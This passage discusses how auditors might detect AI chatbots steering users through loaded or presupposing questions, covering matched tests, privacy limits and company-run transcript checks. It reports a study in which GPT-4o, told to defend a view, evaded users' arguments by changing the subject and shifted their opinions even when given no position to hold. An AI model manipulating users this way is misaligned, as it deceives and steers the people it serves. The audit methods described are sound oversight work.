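Some of the rules discussed earlier depend on intention, such as Anthropic's rule that Claude must not *try* to create a false impression. An auditor can't tell from a transcript what an AI or its operator was trying to do, but can get some evidence by running the matched test with and without the operator's instructions. If removing the council's instructions reduces the 30-point gap to 5 points, those instructions caused most of the gap, whether or not they mention questions.

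An audit has to cover an AI's conversations as well as its instructions, because an AI may adopt tactics that nobody asked for. When Frantzi and colleagues told GPT-4o to maintain that feminism had gone too far, it evaded users' arguments by changing the subject in 55% of conversations, compared with 21% to 27% in the other conditions. It also asked more presupposing questions than when it was told to maintain the opposite, although the instructions were otherwise identical. Even with no position to defend, GPT-4o moved users' opinions 0.37 points on an 11-point scale towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough, compared with people who only recorded their own thoughts.

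Privacy is a more practical obstacle. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and an outside auditor has no right to read those conversations. Matched tests avoid the problem because the auditor supplies the users. But new test accounts have no history, so they won't show how an AI questions someone whose worries it has remembered for a year. Some users agree to share their conversations, and Wang and colleagues took their 100 questions from one such collection, WildChat. People who agree to share may have less sensitive conversations than people who don't.

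The company could run the transcript check itself and publish only the totals, such as how many unsupported premises its AI introduces per thousand questions. Outsiders would have to trust the company's program, but they could test it without seeing private conversations. They would send the company invented transcripts with hidden loaded questions and count how many the program finds.
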